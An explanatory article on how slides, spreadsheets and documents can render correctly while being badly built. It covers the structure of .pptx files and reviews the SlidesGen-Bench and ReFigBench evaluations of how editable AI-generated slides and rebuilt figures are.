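# Slides, spreadsheets and documents that look correct but are badly built

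## How two files can look the same and be built differently

Office files (slide decks, spreadsheets and word-processing documents) contain more than a reader sees. Behind a slide with a column chart there may be a sheet of figures that sets the height of each column, a template that supplies the fonts, and a label that identifies one piece of text as the title. All of this is the file's *structure*. *Rendering* is the step in which a program turns the file into a picture, on a screen or on paper. A *structural defect* is a fault in the structure that does not show in that picture, such as a chart made of drawn rectangles or a total typed into a cell where a formula should be.

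Files like these look finished and are good enough for many readers, but they cause trouble for the next person who has to correct a figure, restyle the deck or listen to it through a screen reader. People have always made such files by hand, and AI systems now make many of them too. Much of the software that scores those systems works from the rendered page.

### What the picture leaves out

The same program can draw identical pictures from two files that are built very differently. Any score that depends only on the picture must then be the same for both files. A better vision model does not help, because the picture doesn't show how the files differ.

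In *Slide2PPT*, Chen, Bu and colleagues (2026) try to rebuild an editable file from an image of a slide. They call exact recovery "generally impossible" because the image doesn't show how the objects were grouped, what lay underneath other objects, or the source data. A chart in the image could have been a picture, a set of drawn shapes or a real chart object, and each of those allows different edits.

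Many differences that rendering hides are harmless. PowerPoint's .pptx format has two variants, Strict and Transitional, and the Library of Congress' *PPTX Strict (Office Open XML), ISO 29500-1* notes that most new files use Transitional markup even when nothing in them conflicts with Strict. This doesn't matter to someone editing the deck in a program that reads both. A hidden difference becomes a defect when it removes something a later user needs.

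*R* also depends on the program that draws the file. The format's standard sets parameters such as margins and fonts but lets developers choose how to flow text, so a slide with live text can look slightly different in two applications. A full-page picture keeps its line breaks and fonts in both, which is one reason people deliberately *flatten* slides, replacing proper objects with a picture or with loose shapes that look the same.

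### Inside a .pptx file

A .pptx file is a zip archive, as anyone can check by changing its extension to .zip and opening it. The format is part of Office Open XML, a standard that the industry body Ecma International approved in December 2006 as ECMA-376 and that is also numbered ISO/IEC 29500. Ecma International's *Office Open XML Overview* (2008) describes the archive as a flat collection of "parts", most of them XML text, and small relationship files that record which part refers to which. For example, a slide that shows a logo contains an ID, which the slide's relationship file matches to an image part stored elsewhere in the archive. editide's *What's in a PowerPoint file?* (2026), a software vendor's walk-through, shows that an unzipped deck contains one XML file per slide, a media folder for pictures, a charts folder, and an embeddings folder for Excel workbooks.

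A valid deck must contain a slide master, a slide layout and a theme as well as slides, according to Microsoft's *Structure of a PresentationML Document*. The theme holds a colour scheme, a font scheme and a set of effects. The master defines formatting and objects for every slide based on it. A layout is a template for one type of slide, such as a title page. Properties pass down from master to layout to slide, and a value set on the slide overrides the inherited one.

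Text and objects join this chain through *placeholders*, which are preformatted containers. *Understanding placeholders*, in the documentation for the widely used Python PowerPoint library python-pptx, lists 18 types, including title, body, chart and table. A placeholder on a slide inherits its position, size, fill, line and font from the layout placeholder with the same index number, which inherits them from the master placeholder of the same type. If a user drags the title two centimetres to the left, the slide stores the new position, which overrides the inherited one. Reapplying the layout removes the new position.

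PowerPoint keeps a chart's data in an embedded Excel workbook, and python-pptx's *Chart* page shows the line of XML that links the chart to the workbook. The chart part can also hold a cached copy of the values. Similarly, a spreadsheet cell stores a value and, optionally, a formula. If there is a formula, the value is the result of the last calculation. Ecma International explains that the caches let a simple program use the results without calculating anything. A program can therefore draw the page from the results alone, so the page may look the same even if the formula or the workbook is missing.

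The format's designers wanted files to stay editable "at the same level of abstraction available to the original creator". Their overview names two ways to fall short of this: reducing a vector drawing to a bitmap, and collapsing a hierarchy of styles into independent ones. But conformance to the standard is purely syntactic, so a deck of thirty full-page screenshots can be a valid .pptx file, and PowerPoint will open it without an error.

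### One slide, built three ways

A slide has the title "Sales rose in every region". Below the title on the left, a table shows sales over two quarters, with North rising from 40 to 46, South from 31 to 35 and East from 22 to 27. On the right, a column chart shows the later quarter. Three files built in different ways can all display this slide.

The picture slide contains one object, an image that covers the whole page.

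The loose-shape slide contains 23 objects: a text box for the title, twelve text boxes that line up as a table of four rows and three columns, three rectangles for the columns of the chart, a line for the axis, three region names and three value labels. Each has its own fixed coordinates. The XML in editide's example places a text box at x = 5359675 and y = 3244334. PowerPoint uses 914,400 units to the inch, so the box begins 5.86 inches from the left edge and 3.55 inches from the top. If the imitation chart uses a twentieth of an inch per unit of sales, North's column is a rectangle 2.3 inches tall, and nothing in the file connects that height to the number 46.

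The native slide contains three objects: a title placeholder, a table with cells, and a chart with its data sheet. These are *native objects*, meaning that PowerPoint handles them as a title, a table and a chart.

| Task | Picture slide | Loose-shape slide | Native slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retype the title | Redraw the image, or cover the old words with a new box | Click and type | Click and type |
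| Add a row to the table | Redraw the image | Add three text boxes, line them up, move whatever is in the way | Insert a row |
| Change North from 46 to 52 in the chart | Redraw the image | Stretch the rectangle from 2.3 to 2.6 inches and retype its label | Type 52 in the data sheet; the column and its label follow |
| Apply a new theme | The image stays as it was | Fonts and colours set by hand stay as they were | Inherited fonts and colours change |

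Even on the native slide, the table and the chart are separate objects, so anyone who corrects North's figure in the chart also has to correct it in the table.

Retyping the title of a single slide is equally easy whether the slide is native or built from loose shapes. The difference appears when somebody wants to change all the titles in a deck at once. *EditPPT* (2026), a system that edits slides on instruction, has to build an extra map from shapes to roles such as title, body and footer, partly so that it can carry out a request about "every slide's title" when the title is an ordinary text box. Loose text boxes also cause trouble when somebody changes a slide's layout. Under the standard, whose wording Microsoft's *Working with Slide Layouts* reproduces, content on an existing slide should map to the corresponding places in the new layout. A loose text box has no corresponding place,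 so it stays where it was.

Real files usually mix hand-set and inherited properties. The text box in editide's example has hand-set coordinates but takes its font and colour from the deck's defaults, so a new theme would apply to them.

### Four kinds of defect

*Text or data can be stored as pixels.* No one can then select, search or edit the words or figures, and a screen reader has nothing to read aloud unless someone has written a description. In the extreme case, the whole slide is a picture, but more often a single chart or table is an image on an otherwise editable slide.

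*Objects imitated with simpler shapes.* This defect is easy to miss because everything on the slide moves when a user drags it. The twelve text boxes above look like a table but are not one. In some flowcharts, the arrows are plain lines instead of *connectors* (lines that attach to two shapes and follow them when they move), so they stay behind when a user moves a box.

An object on a slide may be the right type but have its position and style set by hand, so that it inherits nothing from the master or the layout. One such slide causes little trouble. But if a deck has sixty slides built this way, changing the brand colour takes sixty edits instead of one edit to the theme. A Word heading that is only bold text has much the same fault.

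A file can store a result without the calculation or data behind it. A native chart can lose its workbook and still draw its columns from cached values. The BreakLink command in PowerPoint's programming interface removes the link between a chart and its workbook. The equivalent in a spreadsheet is a hard-coded value, a number typed where a formula or reference should be.

These overlap. A screenshot of a chart has its labels as pixels and its data nowhere.

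### How AI systems come to produce them

Image models draw the whole slide as one picture. In *Beyond Code and Pixels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) name GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro as the current leaders and say such models produce richer compositions than code tends to. They also describe the output as static images, with no separate objects and no text that can reflow. Training can reinforce this lack of structure. *InfoVis* (2026) presents a model that generates and edits slides as images. Each of its training examples for editing consists of a picture before the edit, an instruction and a picture after. For seven of its nine types of edit, the "after" picture comes from a real change to objects in a .pptx file, but the training example leaves out the objects.

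Converting an image back into an editable slide recovers some of the content. *From Dead Pixels to Editable Slides* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns infographics into Google Slides with editable text, but it places the visual elements as images and does not rebuild rich charts or custom shapes. Even systems designed to protect editability make some of these compromises. In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize existing agents for often turning editable content into images. When their own system restyles a deck, it rebuilds text and tables as editable objects but handles "data-critical charts", logos and photographs as images. This is defensible, since redrawing a chart might introduce a wrong value, but it leaves the next user without a data sheet.

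HTML, the language of web pages, is another common starting point. Language models write it fluently, and a browser can render it for checking. DeepPresenter, which Zhou and colleagues compare with their own system, writes its slides in HTML and then converts them to PowerPoint. The result depends on the converter. With *HTML to PPTX Skill*, a set of instructions for an AI agent, the agent opens the page in a browser 1,920 pixels wide, takes one tall screenshot, cuts it into strips and pastes one strip onto each slide. The slides match the browser exactly but contain no text. Microsoft's *html2pptx* (2026), also a skill for agents, produces editable shapes, although mathematical formulas fall back to images, according to the skill. Editable shapes are a clear improvement, but they may not be native tables or placeholders. HTML has no slide layouts, so unless the converter identifies the title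 and assigns it to a title placeholder, the user gets something close to the loose-shape slide.

Scripts that place shapes by coordinates produce the same result more directly. *PPTAGENT* (Zheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional method as a list of elements, each with a type, content, border, size and position. PPTAgent avoids this by editing slides from an existing deck, which keeps their layouts and styles. Scripts can create real charts with python-pptx, but the ones models write often don't. Chen and colleagues had five models rebuild 80 scientific figures as slides. When the models wrote python-pptx code directly, the files contained 24 native charts and 40 native tables in total. With *Slide2PPT*, where the model fills in a typed record for each object and a fixed program builds it, the totals were 77 and 126. Part of the gap comes from scripts that crashed or gave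 unreadable files, since the code route yielded a readable file only 62% of the time. Adjusting for the missing files would raise its totals to about 39 charts and 65 tables, still roughly half the Slide2PPT totals. The counts include objects of the wrong type, so they show how often the models used native objects but are weak evidence of whether those objects were the right choice.

Export filters, the routines that save a file from one program in the format of another, can damage a file even when no AI model is involved. Office Open XML lets a file hold several versions of the same content, such as a newer graphic and a plain picture for older software. A program that cannot read the newer version uses the simpler one, and when it saves an edited file, it writes only the versions it can write. Editing and saving the file in such a program can therefore leave only the picture. An agent that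 runs its work through a converter as a last step risks the same loss, and it won't detect the loss by checking how the page looks.

### Three ways of grading a file

A grader can look at the rendering. PPTEval, the scoring method that came with PPTAgent, has the multimodal model GPT-4o rate a deck from 1 to 5 on content, design and coherence. The design criterion covers colours, layout and readability, and none of the three criteria concerns how the file is built. By the argument about *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*), a grader that sees only the rendering must give all three slides in the worked example the same score. Looking at the rendering is still necessary, because text that runs off the edge of its box, or two overlapping labels, may be obvious on the page but hard to find in the XML.

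An *object audit* lists the native objects in the file, either instead of examining the picture or in addition to it. For the worked example, it would return one image; or 23 text boxes, rectangles and lines; or a title placeholder, a table and a chart, depending on how the slide was built. This immediately reveals whether a slide is just an image or uses loose shapes to imitate native objects, and it takes very little computation. But the audit can only report the categories its programmer gave it. *VLM-SlideEval* (2025), which tests how well vision-language models understand slides, takes its reference data from the PowerPoint XML and sorts elements into text, rectangles, lines, images and tables. That may suit its purpose, but an audit with the same list would have no entry for a native chart. Finding a native chart also doesn't guarantee that it is correct, because, as Chen and colleagues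 point out, it can contain the wrong values.

The remaining method is a *change test*, in which someone makes an edit that a later user might make, renders the result and checks whether everything that should have changed did. If *e* is the edit "set North to 52", then two files with *R*(*a*) = *R*(*b*) can give different pictures *R*(*e*(*a*)) and *R*(*e*(*b*)), which reveals that they are built differently. On the native slide the column grows. The picture slide and the loose-shape slide have no data sheet in which to make the edit. A change test takes more work than the other methods, because somebody has to choose the edits and run them in a real application, and it only covers the edits they try. Chen and colleagues did not run change tests, and they name them as the missing step in their evaluation.

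The step matters because a chart can lose its workbook and still render correctly. An audit that only counts objects records it as a native chart. Someone discovers the fault when they choose "Edit Data" and there is no workbook to open.

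## Nine commercial slide generators compared on looks and editability

In *SlidesGen-Bench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran change tests and some simpler checks on decks from nine commercial slide generators. They scored content, looks and editability separately, and the three systems with the best-looking decks had the three lowest editability ratings.

Some of the nine generators are modes of the same product. Gamma, Quark and two modes of Kimi fill in templates. Zhipu and the ordinary mode of Skywork write the slides in HTML. Google's NotebookLM and the "Banana" modes of Kimi and Skywork use an image model, such as Google's Nano Banana, to draw each slide as a picture.

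The benchmark has 189 source documents. Each one supplies the text and outline for a deck, so a system can't do better just by searching the web well. Yang and colleagues compiled 94 of the documents from Wikipedia. The other 95 call for practical decks such as business plans, product launches and work reports.

### How the benchmark scores content and looks

To score content, Yang and colleagues had language models write ten multiple-choice questions about each document, five on concepts and five on specific data. A model then turned the slides into text and tried to answer the questions from that text alone. Zhipu's decks did best, with 88.3% correct, and Gamma's did worst, with 70.3%. Of the 2,499 wrong answers across all systems, 1,541 occurred because the slides left out the needed fact. The averages don't cover the same documents for every system; for example, Kimi's two template modes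 have no results for business plans or product launches.

The score for looks is the sum of four parts, all calculated from the rendered slides. *Usability* measures the contrast between text and background. If the lightest and darkest parts of a text region have luminance *L*₁ and *L*₂, the contrast ratio is *c* = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), and the region's raw score is ln *c* / ln 21. Black on white has a ratio of 21 and scores 1, while a ratio of 4.5 scores about 0.49. *Engagement* covers how colourful the slides are and how much that varies through the deck. *Harmony* covers how closely the hues fit standard palettes, with a penalty if some slides fit much worse than others. *Rhythm* covers how visually complex the slides are and how much the complexity changes from one slide to the next.

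Yang and colleagues checked this score against human judgment by asking annotators to rank the rendered decks that competing systems had made for the same topic by appearance. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The formula's correlation with the human rankings averaged 0.71, compared with 0.57 for a vision-language model rating the slides and 0.53 for PPTEval. The figure for humans was 0.85. The formula is therefore a reasonable stand-in for people's visual preferences, and a better one than either model-based grader.

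### The six levels of editability

Editability gets a level from L0 to L5. With a .pptx file, the tester works up the levels and stops at the first failure.

| Level | What the file has | What stops a file from reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0, static | A flat image | Nothing; this is the bottom |
| L1, patchwork | Text that a user can select, often with a separate box for each line | The text is pixels, so clicking on it selects the whole background |
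| L2, vector | Whole paragraphs and sharp graphics | A paragraph doesn't wrap inside its box when the tester doubles its length, or icons blur at 400% zoom |
| L3, structural | Grouped graphics and a working slide master | A complex icon comes apart when the tester moves it, or a shape added to the layout doesn't appear on the slides |
| L4, parametric | Charts with data sheets | "Edit Data" is missing or opens no sheet, or the chart doesn't update when a value changes |
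| L5, cinematic | Transitions, animation and embedded media | The slide show is static, or a video doesn't play |

Yang and colleagues use a "knockout rule", under which each failure caps the level a file can get, no matter what else the file contains. For example, a deck with perfect animations and broken charts gets L3.

The L4 test would catch a chart that has lost its workbook, because the tester has to open the data sheet and change a number.

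Of the three versions of the sales slide described earlier, the picture slide gets L0. The loose-shape slide has ordinary text boxes and sharp rectangles, so it reaches L2, but its 23 ungrouped objects keep it from reaching L3. The native slide gets L4 and would need animation to score higher.

Other file types go through fewer tests. A PDF or image gets L0 without further testing. A deck that the tester can open only in a web browser can reach L2 at most.

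### The best-looking systems had the lowest levels

| System | How it makes slides | Looks | Content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Banana | Image model | 27.28 | 83.8% | L1 |
| Kimi-Banana | Image model | 26.58 | 87.1% | L1 |
| NotebookLM | Image model | 22.82 | 74.2% | L0 |
| Zhipu | HTML | 22.06 | 88.3% | L2 |
| Skywork | HTML | 20.69 | 81.3% | L2 |
| Kimi-Standard | Templates | 19.25 | 79.9% | L2 |
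| Kimi-Smart | Templates | 18.30 | 82.1% | L2 |
| Gamma | Templates | 17.09 | 70.3% | L2 |
| Quark | Templates | 16.86 | 81.4% | L3 |

Quark ranks last on looks and is the only system at L3. No system reaches L4, because all nine build charts from static shapes or insert them as pictures. A user who right-clicks on a chart made of shapes sees "Ungroup" in the menu instead of "Edit Data".

The rank correlation between looks and level is −0.85. Both columns are ranked from low to high, and tied systems get their average rank, so the five L2 systems all get rank 6 and the two L1 systems get 2.5. The products of each system's two distances from the mean rank of 5 add up to −46.5. Dividing this sum by √(60 × 49.5), which allows for the spread of the two sets of ranks, gives −0.85. The same calculation for content and level gives −0.05, so the systems that kept more of the source material were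 neither easier nor harder to edit.

### How much nine systems can show

Shuffling the nine levels at random among the systems would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about once in 190 shuffles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation treats the nine systems as independent, but three are modes of Kimi and two are modes of Skywork.

Most of the correlation comes from the difference between the three systems that draw slides as images and the six that don't. Five of those six are at L2. The only evidence left among them is that Quark, the one L3 system, looks worst, which would happen by chance one time in six. Among the three image systems the relation is reversed, since NotebookLM has both the lowest level and the lowest score for looks.

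The result also depends heavily on rhythm. Skywork-Banana beats Quark by 10.4 points, 7.5 of which come from rhythm. Without it, Quark would move from last place to sixth, and the correlation with level would weaken to −0.60. There is no good reason to drop rhythm, since on its own it matched the human rankings better than any of the other three parts did, with a correlation of 0.62. But it isn't clear exactly what it rewards. The main text of *SlidesGen-Bench* defines it as a weighted sum of complexity and variation, while a formula in the appendix gives the best score to a small target amount of variation and deducts points for more.

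*PresentBench* (2026), which covers some of the same products, scores decks against a checklist written for each task. It ranks NotebookLM first, whereas Yang and colleagues rank it third on looks and eighth on content.

A designer can give a handsome slide a real title, table and chart, and put a generated illustration beside them as an ordinary picture, so even a solid correlation wouldn't mean that good structure makes slides ugly. Yang and colleagues plot looks against editability and find no decks that do well on both. They treat this as a gap for developers to fill, which seems right. Among the nine systems, the products that looked best in January 2026 achieved their looks by having an image model draw the page.

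### Problems with the scale

It is odd to rank animation (L5) above native data (L4), because animation doesn't depend on the levels below it. PowerPoint can fade in a slide that is one big picture, and a deck for a board meeting may have live charts but no animation because nobody wants any. Removing the transitions from an L5 deck drops it to L4, although every heading and figure is as easy to change as before. Animation affects what the audience sees, while the lower levels are mostly about what a later user can edit, so a separate score for animation would make more sense. None of the published ratings would change, since no system got past L3.

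The knockout rule causes more trouble. Yang and colleagues justify it by saying that higher levels rely on lower ones, but a chart's link to its workbook doesn't rely on the slide master or on sharp icons. If somebody pastes a blurry logo onto the native sales slide, the slide fails the zoom test and drops from L4 to L1, below the loose-shape slide at L2, even though every edit that was easy before is still easy.

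The L3 test can also pass a badly built file. PowerPoint shows a layout's shapes on every slide that uses the layout, even if all the text on those slides sits in loose boxes. The loose-shape slide therefore already passes the half of the test that concerns the master. If its author selected all 23 objects and grouped them, it would pass the other half and reach L3 without a title placeholder, a table or a chart. Yang and colleagues describe Quark's decks as properly grouped and based on masters, so this is probably not how Quark got its rating, but a developer could add the grouping in one line of code to get a better rating.

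The L4 test starts with the tester finding a chart, but it has no instruction for decks without one. This matters because the benchmark includes topics, such as art therapy and time management, that may not call for a chart.

The scale limits web decks because a tester who sees only a browser window can't confirm that a deck has a slide master or an embedded workbook. But this treats a limit on what the tester can check as a limit on the deck. A web deck can set the fonts for all its slides in one style sheet and draw its charts from a table of numbers, much as a PowerPoint deck uses a master and a data sheet. This won't matter to someone who needs a PowerPoint file, because converting HTML to .pptx often loses some of that structure, so it is fairer to test the converted file for them. The limit could have affected Zhipu and Skywork, which both write HTML. Both are marked as failing L3,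 but the results don't distinguish a test that a deck failed from one that nobody could run.

The rule for PDFs is cruder, because Yang and colleagues class both PDFs and images as "flattened raster containers", although many PDFs contain text that a reader can select and search. In January 2026, Google's *Generate a Slide Deck in NotebookLM* offered only a PDF download. NotebookLM would therefore have got L0 from its file extension alone. The difference between its L0 and the Banana modes' L1 may partly reflect the file type.

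The annotators saw only pictures of the slides, so their rankings support the score for looks but are not evidence about the editability levels. To validate the levels, someone would have to time people making the same edits to files at each level and see whether higher levels save work.

The scale doesn't credit editing a slide by telling a model what to change. The benchmark in *InfoVis* includes 584 such tasks, in which the model edits the slide as an image. NotebookLM offers something similar. According to a later version of its help page, from May 2026, a user can describe a change to each slide, and NotebookLM then generates a new deck. It can't add or remove slides this way, and it doesn't consult the source documents while revising. This may be enough for the person who made the deck, but a colleague who gets the .pptx by email has only PowerPoint's own tools, and L0 fairly describes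 what they can do with it.

### What the products export now

The ratings date from January 2026, and several of the products have changed since then.

**NotebookLM.** Google announced PowerPoint export on 17 February 2026, in a post quoted by the technology site KOCPC. Google's *New ways to customize and interact with your content in NotebookLM* (2026) listed it for Workspace customers on 20 March. PowerPoint export doesn't seem to have made the slides more editable. WPS Office's *How to Convert NotebookLM Slides into Editable PPTs*, a page from August 2026, describes each exported slide as a flat image that includes the text and charts. WPS sells a tool that fixes such files, so it has a reason to stress the problem. If the description is right, NotebookLM would still get L0, but this time because it would fail a test.

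NotebookLM gained a second way to make slides on 8 June, when Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) announced in *Do better research with NotebookLM* that it could write and run code and produce PowerPoint files from the chat. The feature was at first limited to Google AI Ultra subscribers and some business customers. Code can create native charts, but Wuellner and Bin Shafqat don't promise any. On 30 June Google (2026) announced that Gemini could build "fully native and editable presentations" inside Google Slides. So Google now offers picture slides in one product and editable slides in another. Google's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026) announced the new name on 16 July.

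**Gamma.** In Jewett's request on Gamma's feedback board, *Export tables as native PowerPoint tables (editable)*, another user noted that Gamma exported tables as aligned text boxes, like the table on the loose-shape slide. On 28 August 2026 Gamma announced that tables now stay editable in PowerPoint. This is on by default, and users who care more about the exact look can switch it off.

The improvement is real, but it wouldn't raise Gamma's level because the scale has no test for tables. As of November 2026, Gamma's help page warns that PowerPoint exports don't include a slide master layout and that styling is applied on each slide, which is the fault that keeps a deck at L2. It also warns that charts imported from Google Sheets export as static images.

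Gamma's customers have also asked for better charts. In *Native powerpoint chart exports (don't exported as images)*, Vatimbella complained that a consulting firm couldn't edit its charts in PowerPoint. A Gamma designer asked whether editable vector shapes would be enough, but Vatimbella wanted native chart objects so the firm could match them to its brand. Another customer wanted to edit the data behind the charts. These users care most about the step from L3 to L4.

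The benchmark's single Gamma entry is out of date in other ways. Gamma's *Changelog* lists a Studio mode that runs on Nano Banana Pro, and that mode would probably have scored about the same as the Banana modes of Kimi and Skywork. Gamma has since rebuilt its generator as Gamma 5, so its score for looks may have changed as well.

**Kimi** may have dropped its image mode. In May 2026, its *Difference between adaptive and visual* still described a Visual mode that ran on Nano Banana Pro. By August, its *How to Choose a PPT Creation Mode* listed only Smart Layout and Classic Templates, and the international help page described a single, layout-based method. If so, the second-best-looking entry in the benchmark is no longer available. Other companies have moved towards making slides as images. *DeepSlide* (2026), which compares its own slide generator with commercial ones, ran Manus and Coze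 as well as NotebookLM in modes that do this, and calls the approach "increasingly adopted".

Kimi also shows how little the word "editable" can mean. The Product Hunt launch post for its Nano Banana Pro mode (*Hey everyone! Introducing Kimi Slides! Now with Nano Banana Pro*) called the output "editable Notebooklm Slides", and Yang and colleagues rated that mode L1. The two descriptions are compatible, because a user can select and retype the text at L1. In June 2026 Kimi's help page offered an "editable PPTX" download, which could describe anything from L1 to L5.

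**Skywork** publishes a set of instructions that lets AI agents make and edit PowerPoint files through its service. One listed task is turning decks exported from NotebookLM into editable ones, so there is evidently some demand for repairing picture slides. The description doesn't specify whether the repaired charts have data sheets.

The levels for Zhipu and Quark are based only on the January test. This is unfortunate in Quark's case, because its result is the only evidence in the comparison that a commercial generator can produce a working slide master, and a single update to its export could have made that result better or worse since then.

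## Scientific figures rebuilt as slides without their connectors

When the prompt asks for an editable slide, coding agents rarely paste in a picture of the whole page, but they can still build the slide badly. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild 1,000 figures from research papers as PowerPoint slides. When the agents used a toolchain made for PowerPoint, more than nine in ten slides had no connectors, so their arrows would stay behind if somebody moved a box. Slides made with plain Python scripts usually had connectors.

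The figures are overview diagrams, which show a whole method as boxes joined by arrows. Fan and colleagues took one from each of 1,000 preprints on artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision and machine learning. They found the diagrams by searching the captions for words such as "framework" and "pipeline". Authors usually publish these diagrams as flat images, so anyone who wants to adapt one for a talk has to rebuild it.

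### Ten configurations

Each agent was a model running in a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its code. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, MiMo-v2.5 and MiniMax-M3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 also ran in OpenAI's Codex. Each of these five pairs rebuilt every figure once with each of two workflows, which gave ten configurations and 10,000 slides.

In the *direct* workflow, the agent wrote a script with python-pptx. In the *specialised* workflow, it wrote a JavaScript program using the harness's "pptx skill", a package of instructions and tools for PowerPoint files. This workflow also included LibreOffice, so the agent could render a draft and compare it with the source figure. Both prompts contained the sentence "Every component in the image must be included and editable."

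### How the benchmark scores a slide

A program checks that the file opens, contains exactly one slide and renders. A file that fails gets zero, but all 10,000 passed. The program then runs an object audit, and GPT-5.4 awards points based on the source figure, the rendered slide and the audit.

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Text accuracy (*T*) | 20 |
| Meaning and relations, including the direction of arrows (*S*) | 30 |
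| Layout and reading order (*L*) | 15 |
| Editability (*E*) | 25 |
| Visual detail (*V*) | 10 |

The final score is the smaller of *T* + *S* + *L* + *E* + *V* and a cap *c*. The cap is 50 if one picture covers at least 85% of the slide and the slide has few native objects, and 100 otherwise. Relations get the most points because one reversed arrow can change the method the figure describes.

Without the cap, a perfect screenshot could score 75 points, losing only the 25 for editability. That would be more than eight of the ten configurations averaged. The judge is instructed not to reward pasted pictures, but the cap limits their scores even if the judge doesn't follow that instruction.

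The cap applied to only two of the 10,000 slides. Eleven slides had a picture that large, but nine of them had enough native objects to avoid the cap. Fan and colleagues describe pasting as "deterred", but the prompts didn't mention the cap, so the request for editable components is a more likely reason the agents avoided pasting. The agents lost part of the structure, most visibly the connectors. The formula has no cap for lost structure, so the score falls only by the points the judge chooses to deduct.

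### What replaced the connectors

A connector's entry in the file can identify the shapes at its two ends. docx4java's *cxnSp (Connection Shape)*, a copy of the format's reference text, gives the example of a connector that runs from point 3 on Rectangle 1 to point 1 on Rectangle 2. The application works out the route between them. A freeform line can draw the same arrow, but it is an ordinary shape, and its entry lists the points along its path without identifying either rectangle. According to python-pptx's *Line/Connector Shape*, a "freeform connector" is also an ordinary shape, despite its name.

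Each cell in the table below shows the direct result followed by the specialised one. Counts are medians per slide, and editability scores are averages.

| Model and harness | Slides with no connector | Connectors | Other shapes | Editability (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 12.6% → 100% | 17 → 0 | 45 → 72 | 20.6 → 17.6 |
| MiMo-v2.5, Claude Code | 14.1% → 99.6% | 15 → 0 | 48 → 74 | 19.6 → 17.2 |
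| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | 7.6% → 100% | 18 → 0 | 49 → 82 | 20.0 → 17.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 6.3% → 91.8% | 39 → 0 | 80 → 172 | 20.7 → 18.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 6.1% → 96.2% | 42 → 0 | 81 → 158 | 21.1 → 18.3 |

The arrows are still visible on the slides. Fan and colleagues think the specialised toolchains draw them as freeform shapes, which fits the rise in the number of other shapes. In every pair, that rise is larger than the number of missing connectors, so the specialised slides probably also contain more detail, or arrowheads drawn separately from their lines.

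The most likely cause is a JavaScript library called PptxGenJS, which both Anthropic's *pptx* skill and the Codex skill in OpenAI's *Generate slide decks* use to create new decks. A modified version, documented in @shbernal/pptxgenjs' *Interface*, can write true connectors "rather than a plain line shape", which suggests that the standard version can't. This would explain why the same loss occurred with four models and two harnesses, but Fan and colleagues didn't test it, and the skills may have changed since their experiment. Connectors were still possible with these tools, since GPT-5.5 included at least one in 8% of its specialised slides in Codex.

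The skills' instructions do little to make up for this. Anthropic tells agents to keep charts native and to edit the file's XML if the library lacks a chart feature. But its checklist for inspecting the rendered slides doesn't include connectors. OpenAI recommends linking illustrations with "native lines", which could be connectors or plain lines. Its checks cover problems such as overflowing text and substituted fonts.

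Writing python-pptx code directly gave worse results in Chen and colleagues' experiment with charts and tables, but better results here. A specialised tool helps with structure only if it can create the objects the slide needs.

### Some connectors may have been loose

The workflows could differ less than the counts suggest, because a connector doesn't have to be attached to anything. python-pptx's documentation includes examples of connectors that were inserted from PowerPoint's own menus and aren't attached to any shape. A python-pptx script creates a connector from two pairs of coordinates. Attaching an end to a shape takes a separate command, which *Source code for pptx.shapes.connector* labels "experimental".

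Fan and colleagues counted the connectors but didn't report how many were attached to shapes, so some of those on the direct slides might stay behind when a box moves, just as freeform lines do. They would still be easier to repair than freeform arrows, which would need replacing. Microsoft's *Draw or delete a line or connector* explains that dots on a shape's outline mark where a connector can attach, so a user can drag each loose end onto a dot.

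Agents can recover attached connectors from a flat image if the system around them requires it. *One Figure, Every Canvas* (2026) presents a system that rebuilds flowcharts for the diagram editor draw.io and records the source and target of each connector, so the connectors stay attached when a user moves the boxes. A checking agent compares the original image with the rebuilt diagram's rendering and XML, so it may detect a line that looks right but isn't attached to anything.

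### The judge deducted little for the loss

Editability scores fell in all five pairs, but only by 2.1 to 3.0 points out of 25. Specialised slides still averaged 17 to 19 points, although almost none of them had a connector. Those scores are reasonable for someone who only wants to correct a label, since the text is still editable, but too high for someone who wants to insert a step in the middle of a diagram with forty arrows.

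The specialised workflow also improved text accuracy in all five pairs, probably because the agents could look at their drafts. GPT-5.5 in Codex improved the most. The share of its slides that earned less than half the points for meaning and relations fell from 4.9% to 0.5%, and its overall score rose by 3.2 points. Its estimated cost per slide rose from $1.01 to $3.57. The other four pairs cost 1.4 to 2.6 times as much as before, but their overall scores did not rise significantly.

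### What the human raters preferred

Fan and colleagues collected 4,270 valid comparisons from human raters. Each rater saw the source figure and two anonymous slides, then chose the better slide or a tie. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. If one configuration is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins against the lower-rated one is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a tie counting as half a win.

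The table below applies this formula to the two workflows in each pair. It also shows how switching from the direct to the specialised workflow changed the scores from GPT-5.4 and a second judge, Qwen3.6-27B. The Qwen figures are averages over three runs.

| Model and harness | Change, GPT-5.4 | Change, Qwen | Specialised slide's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | −3.0 | −2.2 | 50% |
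| MiMo-v2.5, Claude Code | −2.4 | +0.1 | 56% |
| MiniMax-M3, Claude Code | 0.0 | +4.5 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | +3.2 | +5.6 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | −2.2 | −2.1 | 46% |

The raters preferred the specialised workflow in four of the five pairs. GPT-5.4 had given it the lower score in two of those four, the pairs for Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5. Fan and colleagues conclude that people reward the rendered picture, while the rubric also deducts points for lost structure.

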